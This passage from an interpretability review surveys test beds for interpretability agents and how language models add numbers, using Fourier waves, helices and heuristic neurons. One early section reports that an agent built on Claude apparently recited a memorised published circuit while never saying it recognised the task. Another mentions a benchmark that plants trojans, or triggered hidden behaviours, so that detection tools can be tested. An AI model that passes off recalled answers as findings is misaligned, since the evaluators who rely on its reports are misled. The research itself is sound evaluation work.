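Khan and colleagues left out the famous indirect object identification task, in which a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers published a detailed circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and agents may know the circuit from their training data.

In March 2026, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues showed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this concern is justified. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. The agent seemed competitive, but when they asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the attention heads by number and described the function of each without running an experiment.

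Nothing in the agent's ordinary work revealed this. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the published terminology, and its explanations still contained mistakes. On a different task, Claude didn't recall the published circuit but guessed a similar algorithm.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so it was using the evidence and not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was filling gaps from memory.

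The published explanations were not always right either. One attention head in the language model Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published explanation. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. This can show which heads share a function, but not what that function is.

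None of the six circuits performs modular addition, but the well-known solution to that task has the same weakness, because papers, public code and a popular article describe it. An agent told that a transformer adds modulo 113 could write that the network places numbers on circles at a few frequencies and adds their angles, and it would score well without inspecting the weights. It could also repeat mistakes in the literature, for example by calling the modulo-59 network Model B a Clock because Zhong and colleagues did.

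The key frequencies change from run to run, so an agent asked for those of a new network couldn't answer from recall alone. But an agent that remembers the solution also knows to run a Fourier transform, so the test would measure whether it can apply a known method. That is useful, but easier than discovering a mechanism. Adding the look-up network as a control would at least catch agents that give the same explanation every time.

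Makers of planted circuits have a better defence, because they can write a new program and train a new network for each test. Existing networks are safe only for a while, because Gupta and colleagues published theirs with the labels, and future language models may train on both.

### What success on a toy problem is worth

A more general objection applies to every test bed in this section and to grokked networks. In an interview with Filan (2023), Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student who had written a series of critical posts about interpretability research, argued that engineers working on real safety problems make little use of interpretability tools, and that nobody should expect solutions to toy problems to help with real ones. Casper had also helped develop a benchmark that plants answers an engineer would want to find. It hides trojans in networks, meaning unwanted behaviours that a particular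 trigger sets off, and tests whether tools can find them.

Casper also published two small trained networks in February 2023 and challenged others to recover the rules used to label their training data. Researchers found the rule for the first, which classifies images of handwritten digits. The second is a one-layer transformer that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepted a solution that explained how the transformer works but did not recover the rule, which the solvers argued the network had never learned. Planting a rule in the data determines the correct labels, but training may still produce a different mechanism.

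Lindner and colleagues reply that tests with planted answers are "a minimum bar", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder is unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on data that satisfy all its assumptions. These replies don't answer Casper's point about successes, but they are sound about failures, unless the test bed itself caused them, as the tiny gradients in InterpBench may have done.

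The evidence is mixed on whether results from planted networks carry over to naturally trained ones. The autoencoders that found the most true features in SynthSAEBench also do well in tests on language models, even though they reconstruct activations poorly in both settings. But the ranking of agents changed when Khan and colleagues tried theirs on ten components that help Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model, add three numbers. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the planted circuits, but here human raters judged only one of its ten correct, compared with eight for Claude and six for GPT-5.4. Gemini often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for its causes. The test covered only one circuit, but it shows why a good score on planted circuits can't replace a test on a natural one.

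The following table compares the test beds. Recall of published answers matters only for tools built on language models, because an autoencoder isn't trained on the literature.

| Test bed | Certainty about the mechanism | Natural training | Scale | Risk of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked arithmetic networks | Task answer certain; mechanism inferred and partly disputed | Yes | About 227,000 weights in the modulo-113 transformer | High for the general solution, low for a new network's key frequencies |
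| Tracr | Complete, unless compressed | No, compiled | Small programs; 14 dimensions in the letter-counting example | Low for new programs |
| InterpBench | Job of each component certain within the tested inputs; its inner workings open | Partly, with a prescribed circuit | 86 small networks | Low for new programs, high for the Mary-and-John task |
| SynthSAEBench | Features certain; no mechanism to find | No, generated data | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | Very low, since the directions are random |
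| Sparse Transformer | Active units and their vectors certain; their meaning inferred | Yes, on stories, with forced sparsity | Five layers of 8,192 hidden units | Low so far |

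## Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. They learn ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round at a modulus, and the same weights also handle grammar, facts and code. A language model might contain the same waves and circles as the small networks, but the methods that found them there might not work well on it. The methods might also work and find something else.

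### Waves in the number tokens

Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and many have a single token, with its own embedding, for each whole number up to a few hundred or a thousand. Researchers can put these embeddings in numerical order and take their Fourier transform, as they do for small networks. The waves are easier to describe here by their period, the number of steps after which they repeat. A wave of period 10 depends only on a number's last digit, and a wave of period 2 only on whether the number is even.

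In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. After further training on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. Its embeddings had clear peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and so did the contributions of its later layers to the answer scores. Components with long periods raised the scores of numbers of roughly the right size, and those with short periods raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, for example, one hidden layer raised the scores of all even numbers, which include the answer, 108.

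The researchers then filtered waves out of these contributions and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention | From hidden layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (period above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (period up to about 10) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Hidden layers therefore contribute most to getting the answer's size right, and attention contributes more to getting its remainders right. Removing waves was bound to do some damage, as with the key frequencies in the modulo-113 logits, so the kinds of error are more informative than the fact that errors occurred. Without long waves in the hidden layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the correct last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

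The waves came from training on ordinary text. A network of the same design that learned only addition, starting from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy and had no such peaks. GPT-2-small, a much smaller network, reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text. The embeddings therefore help, but they contain more than waves, so the improvement may not come from the waves alone.

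### From a circle to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without training them further. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers described the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

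A line and one circle make a helix, and they call this version with four circles a generalised helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the helix contains most of what GPT-J uses for addition. The helix did worse than principal components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

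Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, hidden layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect. About 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% accuracy, and replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

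The researchers suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the angle-addition identities to combine two helices into one, but they couldn't find that computation in the model. They therefore call the algorithm "Clock" based on what goes into these layers and what comes out. In small networks, the same kind of evidence did not rule out the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods.

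### Waves or rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a rival account of some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make the right answer a little more likely. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an input is even or falls in a certain range.

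The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the rule applies, and by less on other questions.

The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule in one account and a wave of period 2 in the other, much as a neuron in a permutation network can fit both cosets and representations. The accounts differ on whether the neurons' contributions add up to one systematic calculation, and removing neurons can't settle this because it would do damage either way. Nikankin and colleagues concede that people chose the categories of rules. Questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than questions it got right, so the number of matching neurons didn't explain its mistakes.

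### Why a Fourier peak is not enough

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A list of counts cannot perform addition, so the peaks alone are not evidence of a mechanism for addition.

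The researchers therefore also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing among T remainders and 100% for a perfect probe.

A peak can occur without a readable remainder because the peak depends only on group averages. If the numbers from 0 to 999 are sorted into ten groups by last digit, the total power of the waves that repeat every ten numbers equals 1,000 times the variance of the ten group averages, regardless of how widely each group spreads around its average.

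A version of the construction in the paper's proof makes this concrete. Let the embedding of n be a single number,

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With B = 0.03, numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last-digit groups perfectly. With B = 50, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at 15, 65 and 115, and numbers with each of the other nine last digits lie between each neighboring pair. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so it classifies no more than 10.9% of the numbers correctly. Yet changing B shifts the averages of all ten groups by the same amount, so the peak at period 10 has the same height in both cases.

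Fu and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat chance when there is no power at the relevant periods, but that even very large power doesn't guarantee that one will. They found an example of this in an LSTM, an older design that reads text through a running memory, which they trained on the same 10 billion tokens as a transformer. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet probes on its embeddings did no better than chance.

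Linear probes also have limits. In the example with B = 50, each number still has its own position, so a nonlinear calculation could recover the last digit. A successful probe, like a Fourier peak, still needs an intervention to back it up. Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. This is a little unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations.

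### What makes remainders readable

To find out what makes remainders readable by a probe, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights, either on altered versions of the same text or with restricted access to it. The table gives the probe score for the last digit.

| Change | κ for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
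| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |

The peaks remained after every change. They depend only on how often each number appears, while remainders are readable only with the surrounding words and other nearby numbers.

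The score also depends on the network's design and on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Two newer designs that, like the LSTM, process text through a running memory scored 70 to 80%. The LSTM's score rose from chance to 39% when the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Changing the optimiser from AdamW to the newer Muon raised the transformer's score from 72% to 85% but slightly lowered the score of one of the other designs.

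Whether networks trained only on addition learned remainders depended on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, split numbers. When it cut a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits each, every token of the answer was a sum modulo 1000, plus a possible carry, so the network had to learn modular addition. Probes could then read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either optimiser. When all numbers and their sums fitted into single tokens, no sum wrapped round and the probes stayed near chance, even in a run that generalised. This probably explains why the network that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights had no peaks.

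The number base also mattered. Training on sums in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 made none readable. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires, and 16 does not. That can't be the whole explanation, because small networks form clean waves for prime moduli, which don't split either.

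Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable in eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. Remainders modulo 7 could be read only with near-chance accuracy in all of them except the largest, DeepSeek-V3. In the researchers' own transformer, remainders became readable gradually during training on text, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

### Months on a circle, sums in tens

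Language models also represent months and weekdays as points on circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round a circle of twelve months.

Their evidence comes from interchange interventions, which swap activation values between two questions. They first searched for a few directions in the activations where a swap changes the answer as expected, and this located the addition at layer 18. They then swapped values between tasks. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly.

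The researchers also made swaps in the opposite direction, inserting values from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model then gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both mean September and would share one position on a circle of twelve, but they produced different numbers. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the swap often showed that it had the right total.

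Most of the addition at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. These neurons could therefore form the kind of product the Clock needs, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. For ordinary addition, however, both factors depend on both numbers.

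The result also shows that a model may not use information that researchers can read from it. In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, Fu and colleagues could read remainders modulo 3 almost perfectly and modulo 4 fairly well (κ = 82%). Together these determine the remainder modulo 12, yet Llama-3.1-8B still computes 14 first. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

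### Symbols without a fixed meaning

*In-Context Algebra* used symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so fixed positions on a circle could not help. Each training sequence contained 200 products from small groups, written with 16 symbols.

The transformer learned methods that work on any symbols rather than methods based on waves. If the sequence contains dc = c, then d must be the identity, so dp = p. If it contains xb = g and y is different from b, then xy can't be g, because each element appears only once in a row of a group's table. The model can also copy the answer from an earlier xy or, less reliably, from yx.

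The researchers wrote programs for these methods and counted the questions each could solve. Where copying was impossible, the programs solved 84.7% on average and the model solved 87.3%. The similar totals don't prove that the model uses the same methods. For example, chaining several facts together contributed 16.9 points to the programs' total, but the model scored only about 60% on questions designed to test chaining. The evidence for copying is stronger. Transplanting the output of one attention head from a sequence with a copyable answer raised that answer's probability by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. When the researchers planted a false fact, the head also promoted the false answer.

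Networks use waves again when symbols stand for ordinary numbers. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, where the answer is 36 modulo 59. They held out about 30% of number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The model answered 99.4% of these unseen cases correctly.

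The first layer copies each variable's name to the number assigned to it, and copies the names in the sum to the equals sign. The second layer matches these names to retrieve the numbers, and its hidden layer adds them. When b is 17, this hidden layer receives nearly the same input for b + 19 as for 17 + 19. Exoo and colleagues isolated the part that adds and ran it on all 3,481 pairs, and it scored 99.94%. The input to each of its hidden units varies as a single wave with each number, as in networks that only add. The model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables. The detailed analysis covers one training run, but it shows that a mechanism known from a single-task network can become a reusable part of a larger one.

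The waves also appear outside text. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to add modulo 23, using pictures of letters to represent the numbers. Its hidden layer received mostly products of a wave in a and a wave in b, so attention had already multiplied the waves. This method is closer to the original Clock than the one used by the transformers that add modulo 59.

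### Conditions that do not carry over

Researchers can't run a language model on every possible input, as they can with a small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested every sum of two numbers below 100, but used only one wording per model. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so the findings may not extend to sums like 250 + 310. Researchers can still try every input on a part of a model they have isolated, like the adding part in *Assign and Add*.

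A small network also has one task, so nearly everything in it is relevant. In a language model, researchers first have to find the relevant parts, and which parts are relevant depends on the question. Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four basic arithmetic operations were important only for that operation.

In modular addition, researchers can use the symmetry of the task to work out which waves to look for. Ordinary addition has no modulus, and the periods 2, 5 and 10 reflect the way people write numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose period 100 partly because our number system is decimal. Their peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and disappeared with 361, although later tests confirmed that the model uses this wave. For calendar months, the obvious twelve-fold symmetry was the wrong guide to the addition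 step. The choice of basis already mattered for modular multiplication, and it is harder here because researchers cannot derive the basis from the task alone.

The small transformer's hidden layer needed only ten directions, whereas GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions and represent much more than numbers. Feucht and colleagues used an automated search to find up to 16 relevant directions. Such a search could find directions that work only for the questions it was trained on, so it needs a check on other tasks. As a check, they used waves found with ordinary sums alone to change answers about months, though they had to amplify the waves tenfold.

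Fourier transforms, ablations, interchange interventions and fitted neurons remained useful in language models, but the fits explained less than in networks trained on modular arithmetic. Replacing 433 hidden units with formulas barely changed the loss of the transformer that adds modulo 113, whereas replacing neurons in GPT-J with their fits lost about a quarter of the performance. None of these studies of language models traced the whole calculation through the weights or proved a minimum accuracy over all inputs.
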